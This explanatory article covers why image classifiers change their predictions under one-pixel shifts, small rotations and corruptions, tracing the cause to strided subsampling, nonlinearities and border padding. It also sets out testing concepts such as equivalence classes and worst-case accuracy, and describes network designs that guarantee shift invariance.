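# How image classifiers fail under small shifts, small rotations and natural image corruptions

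## Image classifiers, small transformations and the assumption of uniform input regions

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "bus", "traffic light" or "otter". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks. Their behaviour comes almost entirely from millions of numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts using labelled pictures, rather than from rules written by a programmer. They do well on average, but they can change their answer when a picture shifts by one pixel, rotates by a few degrees or gains a little fog or sensor noise, even though a person would still see the same object.

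Nobody can test an image classifier on every picture that a camera might deliver. Software testers have long handled this problem by sorting inputs into sets that the program should treat alike and testing one member of each set. It is unclear whether such sets exist for an image classifier, and the answer depends on how strictly one defines "alike".

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, and a colour image of that size has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers. Here each value lies between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). The network computes one score per label from this array, and the label with the highest score is the top-1 prediction, written f(x) for an image x. When the two highest scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the scores can change the prediction.

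Most networks in the older literature are convolutional. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, typically 3 by 3, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form a feature map, a new grid of numbers that are high wherever the local pattern resembles the weights. Further layers do the same to the feature maps. Pooling layers replace each small neighbourhood with its maximum or average. Near the end of many networks, global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean. To save computation, most designs also subsample. A layer with a stride of s keeps only every s-th value in each direction, so five layers with a stride of 2 shrink a side of 224 values to 7.

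A vision transformer, the main alternative, starts by cutting the image into square patches. A 224 by 224 pixel image cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, and later layers mix information between all the patches. The grid is fixed, so if the picture moves one pixel to the right, every patch loses its rightmost column of pixels and gains a new column on its left. In effect, the first layer is a convolution with a stride of 16.

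*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), which proposes ways to adapt car-safety rules to learned components, defines two desirable properties of a function whose input is transformed. A function F is invariant to a transformation g if the output stays the same, meaning F(g(x)) = F(x) for every input x. It is equivariant if F(g(x)) = g′(F(x)), where g′ is a matching change of the output, as when a feature map moves along with the picture. The paper's example of invariance is a pedestrian detector whose answer should stay the same when the image shifts one pixel to the right.

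Convolution with a stride of 1 is equivariant to shifts, except for effects at the image border, and averaging over the whole feature map then gives invariance. The 2018 proposal recommends convolutional networks for tasks that need translational invariance, based on this kind of reasoning. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that commonly used networks lack this invariance. The reasoning omits strides greater than 1, which introduce aliasing, the distortion that occurs when a signal is sampled too coarsely for the detail it contains.

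### Shifts, turns and corruptions

A one-pixel shift can be defined in several ways, because something has to fill the strip that the move uncovers. In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Both pictures contain the same pixel values, which simplifies the mathematics, but the result can be unrealistic. For example, the front bumper of a bus may reappear behind its tail. In a crop shift, a window moves over a larger picture, so one column of the scene drops out and a new one comes in, as when a camera turns slightly. A guarantee for cyclic shifts therefore does not automatically apply to a camera. Azulay and Weiss used crop shifts and a third method, in which they placed a reduced picture on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. This keeps the whole picture in view, but the black border is unlike most photographs.

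For rotations, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used a notation that covers turning and shifting together. Put the origin at the centre of the image and let φ be the angle. The pixel at (u, v) goes to

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + δu
v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + δv

Here the matrix with rows (cos φ, −sin φ) and (sin φ, cos φ) rotates the image, and (δu, δv) is the shift in pixels. A rotation of one degree leaves the centre in place and moves a point at the edge of a 224-pixel image by about two pixels. The new positions seldom fall on whole pixels, so the program must estimate values between them. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. If the point lies a fraction a of the way across and b of the way down between them, the weights are (1−a)(1−b), a(1−b), (1−a)b and ab. This averaging blurs the rotated image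 very slightly.

A corruption is a degradation that no adversary designed, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. Benchmarks number its severity, often from 1 to 5. The numbers only rank strength, so severity 4 need not be twice as strong as severity 2. Noise is also random, so applying the same type of noise to an image twice at the same severity produces different pixel values.

A one-pixel shift looks tiny to a person, because it moves everything by less than half a per cent of the picture's width and leaves the relations between the parts intact. The pixel distance, which compares the two pictures position by position, can still be large. In a 224-by-224 grey-scale picture of a fence with black and white stripes one pixel wide, a sideways shift by one pixel turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. The Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, is then √50,176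 = 224, the largest value possible for a picture of that size. Brightening a uniformly grey picture by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice either, gives a distance of about 0.9. Few photographs are as extreme as the fence, but every sharp edge adds to the distance in the same way. Engstrom and colleagues made this point against the habit of defining "visually similar" by a small pixel distance. A network that withstands every change within a small pixel distance may have no protection against a shift.

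### Equivalence classes and boundary values

In testing, an equivalence class is a set of inputs that the tester expects the system to treat alike, so one member can be tested in place of all the others. For example, a speed limiter in a delivery van receives a requested speed as a whole number from 0 to 250 km/h, passes on requests up to 120, and reduces higher ones to 120. The specification gives two classes of valid input, 0 to 120 and 121 to 250, so testing one value from each, such as 60 and 180, should be enough.

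If the programmer typed "greater than 121" instead of the specified "greater than 120", both tests would still pass, but a request for 121 would not be reduced. *DSpec2Test* (2026), which describes a tool for generating tests from specifications, adds boundary values because off-by-one errors like this often occur at the edges of classes. For the speed limiter, these values are 0, 120, 121 and 250, with −1 and 251 just outside the valid range, and the test at 121 exposes the fault.

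Both techniques are standard practice in the car industry. In part 6 of ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, ISO (2018) lists equivalence classes and boundary values among the methods for deriving software unit tests. It recommends both at the lowest of its four integrity levels, A, and highly recommends them at levels B to D. (ISO 26262 deals with faults; a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, where the risk comes from insufficiencies.)

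An equivalence class can consist of several separate intervals. In *Inferring Equivalence Classes from Legacy Undocumented Embedded Binaries for ISO 26262-Compliant Testing*, De Luca, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) recovered classes from compiled car firmware by tracing which inputs lead to which outputs. One function they analyzed writes a 1 for inputs above 1344, a 2 for inputs from 540 to 688 and a 3 for everything else, so its third class has two separate pieces. These thresholds are in the program, so an analyst can find them.

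It is unclear what would correspond to those thresholds in a neural network. Cantone (2020), in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a study of the aviation software guideline DO-178C, proposed that two inputs belong to the same class if they make the program follow the same code path. This rule works for the speed limiter, but a neural network typically carries out the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every picture, so the rule would put all pictures into one class. Boundary values are also hard to define for images. A number has a minimum and a maximum, but *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) describes image inputs as high-dimensional and their partitions as unclear.

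Grouping pictures by the label the network gives them produces a true partition. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) discusses such an approach and expresses doubt that it carries over to complex recognition systems. A more basic difficulty is that some of the pictures labelled "bus" may show lorries, and the tester cannot tell which from the label alone.

Engineers working on automated driving have tried grouping inputs by scene instead. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) start from expert categories such as "sunny, straight road" and treat the members of a category as equivalent as long as all available tests agree. If the detector missed a white car on a sunny but snow-covered road, the category would have to be split. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 50 categories with two values each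 give 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion.

### Regions around an image

A more modest proposal is to start from one picture and group it with its own slight variations. Let T_θ be a transformation with settings θ, for example θ = (δu, δv, φ) for a shift and a turn, and let Θ be the set of settings that the tester allows. The region around an image x is then

R(x) = {T_θ(x) : θ in Θ}

For a corruption, θ specifies the severity and, if there is noise, the random draw. Θ has to be small so that the true label y stays the same throughout the region. The classifier is correct on a member of the region if f(T_θ(x)) = y and incorrect otherwise.

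Such regions are not equivalence classes in the strict mathematical sense, because closeness is not transitive. In a transitive relation, if a is related to b and b to c, then a is related to c. In Cantone's example, "related" means "at most 2 apart", so 3 is related to 5 and 5 to 7, but 3 is not related to 7. The same is true of images, since a hundred shifts of one pixel each add up to a large one.

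Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, observed that overlapping groups can each have a single verdict only if their verdicts match where they overlap. In a long chain of small shifts, each picture's region overlaps the next, so if every region had a single verdict, they would all have the same one. If a network is right at one end of the chain and wrong at the other, at least one region along the chain must therefore contain both right and wrong answers.

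### Three strengths of uniformity

In the strictest sense of "alike", the program is either correct on every input in the region or incorrect on every one. Hamlet and Taylor call such a region homogeneous. A single test then shows whether the program is correct on the whole region. But they also noted that knowing a region is homogeneous requires something close to a proof about the program, and the test adds little to such a proof.

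Uniformity between tested points asks for less. If the tested values of a parameter pass, the untested values between them pass too. A tester who checks rotations of 0, 1 and 2 degrees and then signs off the whole range is relying on this. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, wrote out the general assumption, which testers usually leave unspoken. For a property P and tests t₁ to tₙ it reads

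P(t₁) and P(t₂) and … and P(tₙ) ⇒ P(x) for all x

They argued that testers should state the hypothesis openly and choose the tests to suit it, since a stronger hypothesis permits fewer tests.

The weakest version of the uniformity assumption is that every image in the region has the same probability of failure, although individual outcomes vary. SWEN90006's *Input Partitioning*, a set of university course notes, defines equivalence classes as values that are equally likely to produce failures. A fixed network always gives the same answer for the same array, so the probability here comes from choosing θ at random. The assumption then means that no part of the region is known to be worse than the rest.

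An invented example shows how the three readings of uniformity differ. A photograph of a bus can shift sideways by 0 to 99 pixels, and the classifier is wrong at shifts 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93. Exact uniformity fails because the classifier is right at shift 2 and wrong at shift 3. Uniformity between tested points also fails, because a tester who tries shifts 0, 10, 20, …, 90 sees ten passes and misses all ten failures. The third reading, a uniform failure rate, holds. Any ten neighbouring shifts contain exactly one error, so for a tester who does not know the pattern, a failure rate of 10% describes every part of the region equally well. This reading would fail too if the ten errors all lay between shifts 50 and 99. The average would still be 10%, but the rate would be zero in the first half and 20% in the second.

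Each reading calls for a different kind of testing. If the failure rate p is the same throughout the region, the tester draws settings at random, and n independent draws reveal at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the bus, 29 draws give about a 95% chance of finding a failure. Dividing the region further would not improve that chance. Hamlet and Taylor's simulations gave a similar result for ordinary software. Partition testing did only slightly better than random testing over a wide range of assumptions, and clearly better only where some classes had failure rates far above the average.

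Large collections of test inputs do seem to contain such concentrations. *TopoMap* (De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella, 2025) grouped inputs by their features, without looking inside the network under test, and then checked which groups exposed deliberately planted faults. Selected groups holding 9% of the inputs exposed the planted faults every time, while random selections of the same size exposed them 65% of the time. This is evidence that failure rates vary across a whole dataset, but it doesn't show whether they vary within the small region around one picture.

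### Consistency and worst-case accuracy

Two measures recur in the experiments. Consistency is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged:

consistency = Pr[ f(T_θ(x)) = f(x) ]

with x drawn from the test images and θ from Θ. Azulay and Weiss report the complement, the probability that the top-1 prediction changes. The true label does not enter into it, so a classifier that answers "dog" to everything has perfect consistency.

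Worst-case accuracy does use the label. It is the share of images classified correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. Let c(x, θ) be 1 if the prediction for T_θ(x) is correct and 0 if it is not. For N test images,

worst-case accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min over θ of c(xᵢ, θ)
average accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ mean over θ of c(xᵢ, θ)

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed average accuracy over the same set, because each image's lowest score is at most its mean score. When Θ is finite and every setting counts in the mean, the two accuracies are equal only if, for each image, the classifier is right at every setting or wrong at every setting. Any gap between them is therefore direct evidence against exact uniformity. The gap can be very large. If every test image behaved like the bus, average accuracy would be 90% and worst-case accuracy zero.

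A continuous range of angles has infinitely many values, so they can't all be tested. Engstrom and colleagues searched a finite grid of shifts and angles, which can miss failures between grid points. Worst-case accuracy measured on a grid is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy over the continuous range. The two are equal only if the classifier's output is uniform between grid points for every image it classified correctly at all of them.

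## Theory: why subsampling makes the output depend on pixel position

The idea that convolution and global average pooling together make a network invariant to shifts dates back to the earliest convolutional designs. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima argued that the output of the final layer of his neocognitron, the forerunner of today's convolutional networks, would not change when the input shifted, because every layer was convolutional. This argument is valid for a network that never subsamples, but one step fails if any layer has a stride greater than 1.

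### The proof for a stride of one

Let r(x) be the value of a feature map at position x, and move the picture by s pixels. A convolution with a stride of 1 uses the same weights everywhere, so its output moves by s as well. Between convolutions, networks apply a nonlinearity, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero and keeps the rest. ReLU treats each value separately, so the map still moves as a whole. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, chain these steps together. If every layer's output moves along with its input, the final map does too, and it becomes r(x + s). Its global sum is

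Σₓ r(x + s) = Σ_z r(z), where z = x + s

If the shift is cyclic or the map has no edges, z runs over all positions as x does, so the sum and the average stay the same. This holds for any weights and any picture, including pictures unlike anything in the training set.

With a stride of d, the network keeps only the values of the map r at positions 0, d, 2d and so on. After a shift of s, it adds up r(id + s) over all whole numbers i. These are the same values as before only if s is a multiple of d. For any other shift, the network adds up a different selection of values from the same map.

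### Eight numbers, pooled in pairs

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a one-dimensional example. Take the signal

0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1

and replace each pair with its maximum. The result is 0 1 0 1, with a sum of 2. Now shift the signal cyclically by one place to the left, to 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. The pairs now give 1 1 1 1, with a sum of 4. A shift by one more place brings the sum back to 2.

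Zhang describes max-pooling as two operations. The first takes the maximum of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 for the original signal. If the input shifts, this list shifts with it. The second operation discards every other value, and it alone makes the output depend on the input's position. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values gives 0 1 0 1, and keeping the others gives 1 1 1 1.

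### The sampling theorem

Under the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, samples determine a whole signal, including the parts between them, if the signal contains only waves slower than half the sampling rate. A layer with a stride of s meets this condition when every wave in the feature map has a period longer than 2s pixels. Faster waves produce the same samples as slower waves, which is called aliasing. For example, if a picture shows a fence with alternating black and white stripes one pixel wide, keeping every second column leaves a plain black or a plain white picture, depending on which column is kept first.

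The same thing happens to the eight numbers. The maxima add up to 6, and adding them with alternating signs, 0 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 − 1, gives −2, which measures the fastest wave the list can represent. The two subsampled sums are (6 − 2)/2 = 2 and (6 + 2)/2 = 4, so this wave makes the two averages differ. Blurring the list with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ before subsampling removes the wave. Zhang then obtains 0.5 1 0.5 1 for one position and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the other, and both add up to 3. Anti-aliased networks build on this blurring step.

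### Shiftable feature maps

The problem was known long before modern networks. In *Shiftable Multiscale Transforms*, Simoncelli, Freeman and colleagues (1992) studied wavelet transforms, which use convolution and subsampling to split a signal into bands of coarse and fine detail. They chose a signal that produced a single non-zero coefficient. When they moved the signal by one sample, its energy spread over many coefficients in several bands. They wrote that "we cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling" unless the translation is a multiple of every subsampling factor in the system.

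Simoncelli and colleagues proposed a weaker property, shiftability. A subsampled map is shiftable if weighted sums of the retained values reproduce the response at every position, including those that subsampling dropped. By the sampling theorem, this means that the map has no aliasing. They proved that a transform is shiftable exactly when the sum of its squared coefficients stays constant under every translation of every input. For an ordinary wavelet transform, they plotted this sum for all 64 cyclic shifts of a 64-sample signal, and it varied widely.

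Azulay and Weiss extended the idea to global pooling. Let xᵢ be the retained positions. The map is shiftable if there is a fixed function B such that, for every x,

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

They claim that the sum over the retained positions then stays the same when the picture moves. To prove it, add up both sides over all positions x and swap the order of the sums:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

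The inner sum K is the same for every i because shifting B does not change its total. The left-hand side is the full sum, which is constant by the stride-one proof. The sum over the retained positions is the full sum divided by K, so it is also constant.

A feature map that detects a dog's eye might respond with 1 when the eye is at the centre of its view and 0 otherwise. Subsampling with a stride of 2 keeps the 1 if the eye is at an even position and discards it if the eye is at an odd one, so the global sum is either 1 or 0 depending on the eye's position. A broader detector might respond with 1 at the eye and ½ at the positions on either side. The network then keeps the 1 when the eye is at an even position and the two halves when it is at an odd one, so the sum is always 1.

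Shiftability is sufficient for a constant sum but not necessary. In Zhang's blurred example, both sums are 3 even though the signal isn't shiftable, since the values 0.5 and 1 can't be recovered from four samples that all equal 0.75.

A similar property exists for rotation. A directional derivative measures how quickly brightness changes in a given direction. At an angle θ, it equals cos θ times the horizontal derivative plus sin θ times the vertical one, so two filters are enough to compute the response at every angle. Simoncelli and colleagues call such a set shiftable in orientation. Ordinary training does not force learned filters to have this property. A small rotation also moves each part of the picture by a different amount, so every detector that aliases under shifts can alias under rotations.

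### How the strides add up

Strides multiply from layer to layer. Zhang traced this through a 13-layer VGG network (a plain stack of convolutions and max-pooling) using cyclic shifts of 32 by 32 pixel pictures. Up to the first subsampling step, the feature maps moved perfectly with the picture. After it, they did so only for shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that number. After five steps it is 32, the full width of the picture, so no shift that changes the picture is guaranteed to move the feature maps with it.

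For InceptionResNetV2, a much deeper network, Azulay and Weiss give a total subsampling factor of 60. Exact invariance is then guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or 1 in 3,600 (60²) of the possible translations. The factor is probably too high. It would reduce the network's 299 × 299 pixel input to a final grid of about 5 × 5, but *Multi-Label Classification on Remote-Sensing Images* (2022) describes the last three stages as grids of 35 × 35, 17 × 17 and 8 × 8. Five strides of 2 would give a factor of 32, and exact invariance would still be guaranteed for only 1 in 1,024 translations.

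### Why blurring the picture does not cure it

If a network were purely linear, blurring the input would be enough to prevent aliasing, since a linear layer cannot create a wave that its input lacks. But with a total subsampling factor of 32, the blur would have to remove every wave with a period of 64 pixels or less, leaving a picture 224 pixels wide with about as much detail as a mosaic of 7 by 7 tiles.

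Real networks are not linear, and Azulay and Weiss show in a small example why blurring then fails. A signal of seven numbers has a single 1 in the middle. Blurring it with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 gives 0 1 4 6 4 1 0, and keeping every second value gives 0 4 4 0. If the 1 starts one place further left, the result is 1 6 1 0. Both add up to 8, so the blur has worked so far. Next, the layer subtracts 5 from every value and applies ReLU. The first signal becomes 0 0 0 0 and the second 0 1 0 0, so the sums differ again. (The published table has a 6 in place of the 1, which does not affect the argument.)

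Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023), in *Alias-Free Convnets*, explain the effect in terms of frequencies. Squaring a wave produces a wave of twice the frequency, and a polynomial of degree d raises the highest frequency by a factor of at most d. But ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, which creates arbitrarily high frequencies, and no finite increase in resolution can represent them all. Later layers add to the problem even if they do not subsample, because the fine detail they create has to fit on the coarse grid produced by an earlier stride.

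The stride-one proof covers only whole-pixel shifts, but when a camera turns, the scene rarely moves by a whole number of pixels. For example, suppose a wave with a period of four pixels is sampled as 1, 0, −1, 0. ReLU turns these samples into 1, 0, 0, 0, which add up to 1. If the wave moves by half a pixel, the samples become 0.71, −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, and after ReLU they add up to 1.41. The sum changes by 41% even without subsampling.

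### Position information from the borders

The proofs so far assume that the picture has no edges. At a real border, a 3 by 3 filter reaches past the last pixel. Most networks fill the gap with zeros, and this zero padding marks where the picture ends.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed the same small picture in either the top-left or the bottom-right corner of a black image and trained a network to tell them apart. The network had a single convolutional layer with one 5 by 5 filter, followed by ReLU and a global maximum. A shift-invariant network would do no better than chance, but this one classified every image correctly. A filter can do this if its response lands slightly above and to the left of the object, because the response then falls outside the map when the object is in the top-left corner but stays inside it when the object is in the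 bottom-right.

Networks also use this information when the task does not call for it. In a second experiment, networks had to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. One class always appeared near the top of the training images and the other near the bottom. A four-layer network with zero padding scored 99.8% on test images with the same arrangement but 8.4% when Kayhan and van Gemert swapped top and bottom, because it had mostly learned the blocks' height in the image instead of their left-right order. With circular padding, which wraps the image around, it scored 73.7% on both sets.

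The effect reaches far into the image because each layer carries border information further inward. In the same study, a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, could still learn to tell the two positions apart with a 128-pixel black border around the image. That border is wider than the 112 pixels from the edge to the center of a 224-pixel image.

Networks trained for ordinary classification contain position information too. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, froze two such networks and trained a small extra layer to read each point's horizontal coordinate from their features. The rank correlation with the true coordinate was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, against 0.01 when the extra layer read the raw pixels. Zero padding supplied more position information than padding that reflects, repeats or wraps the image. According to *Global Pooling,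 More than Meets the Eye* (2021), position information survives global pooling because individual channels encode it and pooling averages each channel separately. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that networks devote 1% to 3% of their complexity to the edges of the image.

Information about position is sometimes useful, since photographs tend to have sky at the top and sofas at the bottom, but it can also do harm. *Mind the Pad* (2020) traces blind spots in the detection of small objects to padding that a network applies unevenly on opposite sides. Even a shift by an exact multiple of the total stride can change a standard network's output, because it changes the object's distance from the padded border.

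### Patches and position encodings

Vision transformers subsample in their first step, because cutting a picture into patches of p by p pixels acts as a convolution with a stride of p. Each patch becomes a token, which is a list of numbers. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under cyclic shifts, a one-dimensional signal cut into patches of length L has exactly L token representations. A shift of L or more reproduces one of these with the tokens in a rotated order. A picture cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels therefore has 256 sets of tokens, and neighbouring shifts always produce different sets.

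Some transformers, such as the Swin family, subsample again by merging neighbouring tokens between stages, which is another strided convolution. In Swin, tokens also exchange information only within fixed windows, and Rojas-Gomez and colleagues note that any shift that is not a multiple of the window size changes which tokens share a window.

Transformers also need information about where each patch came from, because the attention that mixes the tokens ignores their order. An absolute position encoding adds a fixed vector to each token according to its place in the grid. Moving the picture by one whole patch then pairs every token with a different encoding, so equivariance is no longer guaranteed even for shifts by multiples of p. Relative encodings depend only on the offset between two tokens, and papers seem to disagree about their effect. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*,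 hold that they preserve equivariance for shifts by whole patches, while *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) lists Swin's version among the parts that break it. At least part of the difference comes from the borders, because a cyclic shift can move two neighbouring tokens to opposite edges, where an ordinary relative encoding treats them as far apart.

Trained models with the same type of position encoding can retain very different amounts of position information. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula that predicts a patch's coordinates from its final features, using microscope images with no natural top or bottom. The formula explained 97% of the variation in the coordinates for DINOv3, a model trained on unlabelled pictures, but 9% for EVA02, although both models use rotary encodings, a relative type. It explained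 12% for CLIP, which was trained on pictures with captions and uses absolute encodings. The training task appears to matter more than the encoding, but the study doesn't establish why.

### A lattice of equivalent shifts

For a network with a total stride of s and circular padding, the cyclic shifts of an image fall into equivalence classes. Two shifts are equivalent if their horizontal offsets differ by a multiple of s and their vertical offsets do too. Unlike closeness, this relation is transitive, and the network gives the same answer for every shift in a class. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 cyclic shifts. With s = 32, they form 1,024 classes of 49 shifts each, so 1,024 tests would cover them all.

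Each of these classes is a lattice, a regular grid of points 32 pixels apart, so two shifts that differ by one pixel are always in different classes. A tester therefore can't treat the small region around a picture as uniform. Testing shifts of 0, 32, 64 and 96 pixels repeats the same test four times and gives no information about the 31 shifts between each consecutive pair. Standard networks follow the lattice only approximately because they use zero padding.

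In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) trained simple networks with global average pooling on handwritten digits and measured accuracy at many shifts. Accuracy rose and fell with a period equal to the size of the pooling window, for windows of 2, 3 and 4 pixels. With 2-pixel windows, it peaked at shifts of 2, 4 and 6 pixels. In a modified VGG-16 with enlarged digits, the pattern shrank to faint vertical bands, with a loss of at most about 4 percentage points at a size of 128 by 128 pixels. These are toy conditions, and the digits are all centred in the same way, which may explain why errors on different images line up at the same shifts. In varied photographs, the same effect could be present in every image and still average out.

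Aliasing alone does not determine whether the label changes. In the example with eight numbers, the average after pooling alternates between 0.5 and 1. A classifier that outputs "striped" when the average exceeds 0.75 therefore changes its label with every one-pixel shift. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, the label never changes, even though the aliasing is the same.

Sundaramoorthi and Wang come closest to bridging this gap. For a subsampled layer with smooth filters, they prove that a shift of s pixels changes the pooled features by at most C|s|, for a constant C. The label stays the same if the resulting change in the scores is smaller than the difference between the top two. But C grows with the number of pixels and the size of the weights, so the bound may be too loose to help. The difference between the top two scores also varies from picture to picture. A clear photograph of a bus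 may keep its label at all 1,024 alignments, while a photograph that the network scores almost equally as a bus and a lorry may change label after a one-pixel shift.

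## Guarantees by construction: networks designed to ignore shifts

A network that never subsamples would treat all cyclic shifts of a picture alike, but it would need much more computation. Zhang estimates that removing the strides from a small VGG network multiplies the computation by 4 in its second block and by 256 in its fifth. Running the ordinary network on every shift of a 32 by 32 pixel picture takes 1,024 times as much computation as running it once. Adding global average pooling takes little computation, but it leaves the strides in place. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues added it to VGG-16, the average relative loss of performance under shifts fell only from 0.09 to 0.05. Other designs keep the strides and try to stop them from affecting the output.

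### Blurred pooling

Zhang replaces each max-pooling layer with one that takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then keeps every second value. In place of a convolution with a stride of 2, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies ReLU, blurs and subsamples. The blurring weights are fixed, for example (1, 2, 1)/4 in each direction, or (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16 for a stronger blur. The first filter kept the pooled sum at 3 in the eight-number example. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of the wider filter, consistency on small pictures fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, because ordinary training does not explicitly reward consistency.

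The main tests used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared a network's labels for two randomly shifted crops of each test picture. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, the wider filter raised the share of pairs with matching labels from 89.2% to 91.3%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, though Zhang had reason to expect a drop because blurring discards detail. It rose at least slightly in all nine networks tested. The method also helped with changes it was not designed for. In clips of a gradually rotating picture, the label changed between consecutive frames 5.7% of the time, down from 6.8%.

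But blurring does not guarantee that the network's output stays the same under a shift. In the eight-number example, the layer passes on either 0.5 1 0.5 1 or 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, depending on the shift. The two lists have equal sums, but a later ReLU can make the sums differ again. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) point out that even a perfect low-pass filter would not prevent this, since the two lists would still differ.

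### Choosing the grid from the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, makes the two lists identical. A stride of 2 in both directions leaves four possible grids of values to keep, and a standard network always keeps the one in the same position. Moving the picture by one pixel reorders the four grids but doesn't change their values, apart from shifts within each grid. The adaptive layer keeps the grid with the largest norm (the square root of the sum of its squared values).

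In the one-dimensional example, the list of maxima is 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. The two candidates are 0 1 0 1, whose squares sum to 2, and 1 1 1 1, whose squares sum to 4, so the layer keeps the second. After a shift by one place, the candidates swap positions, but the layer still keeps 1 1 1 1, so ReLU has no difference to amplify. If the network also has circular padding and global average pooling, its output is the same for every whole-pixel cyclic shift. This holds for any weights, so the network is fully consistent even before training.

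Chaman and Dokmanić tested ResNet-18 on ImageNet with random cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels. Consistency was 80.4% for the ordinary network, 87.9% with the wider blur and 100% with adaptive sampling, which also raised accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. In theory, adaptive sampling can fail only when two grids have equal norms. When they combined it with blurring, such ties affected 2 or 10 of the 50,000 test images, depending on the filter.

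With this guarantee, the 1,024 equivalence classes of cyclic shifts in a network with a total stride of 32 become a single class, so a tester needs only one test.

Several later designs give the same guarantee in other ways:

- Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, let a small network score the candidate grids, so that training can find a better rule than the largest norm.
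- For vision transformers, Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compare all possible alignments of the patch grid and keep the one whose tokens score highest. They choose the attention windows in a similar way and measure relative positions around the edges of the image.
- Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, summarise a feature map by weighted sums centred on its maximum, which moves with the picture. Their abstract speaks of "arbitrary spatial shifts", but the theorem covers only whole-pixel cyclic ones.

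A different approach leaves the trained network unchanged. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) averages a vision transformer's outputs over several alignments of the patch grid, which requires one full run per alignment. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels have 256 possible alignments, and an average over only some of them can still change when the image shifts.

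Adaptive sampling has two important limits. The first is that a half-pixel shift creates new pixel values instead of rearranging the old ones, so the candidate grids no longer match. Michaeli and colleagues tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and found that adaptive sampling raised half-pixel consistency only from 92.0% to 93.2%. The second limit is the image border. Chaman and Dokmanić repeated their experiment with standard zero padding and crop shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. Under these more realistic conditions, ResNet-18 was 95.1% consistent both with adaptive sampling and with the wider blur alone, which has no guarantee.

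### Alias-free networks

To guarantee that it ignores shifts of a fraction of a pixel, a network has to treat its feature maps as samples of a continuous signal and avoid aliasing at every step, including the nonlinearities. Michaeli and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt's activation function, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU), with a learned quadratic, a₀ + a₁x + a₂x².

The original grid can represent frequencies up to B. Squaring a signal on that grid produces frequencies no higher than 2B, so a slightly finer grid is enough.

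1. The layer interpolates the feature map onto a grid 1.5 times as fine, which can represent frequencies up to 1.5B.
2. It applies the quadratic, which creates frequencies up to 2B. Those above 1.5B don't fit on the finer grid, and aliasing turns them into frequencies between B and 1.5B.
3. A low-pass filter removes everything above B, including all the aliased frequencies.
4. The layer returns to the original grid.

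What remains below B is exactly what squaring the continuous signal would have produced. No finite grid would achieve this for ReLU or GELU.

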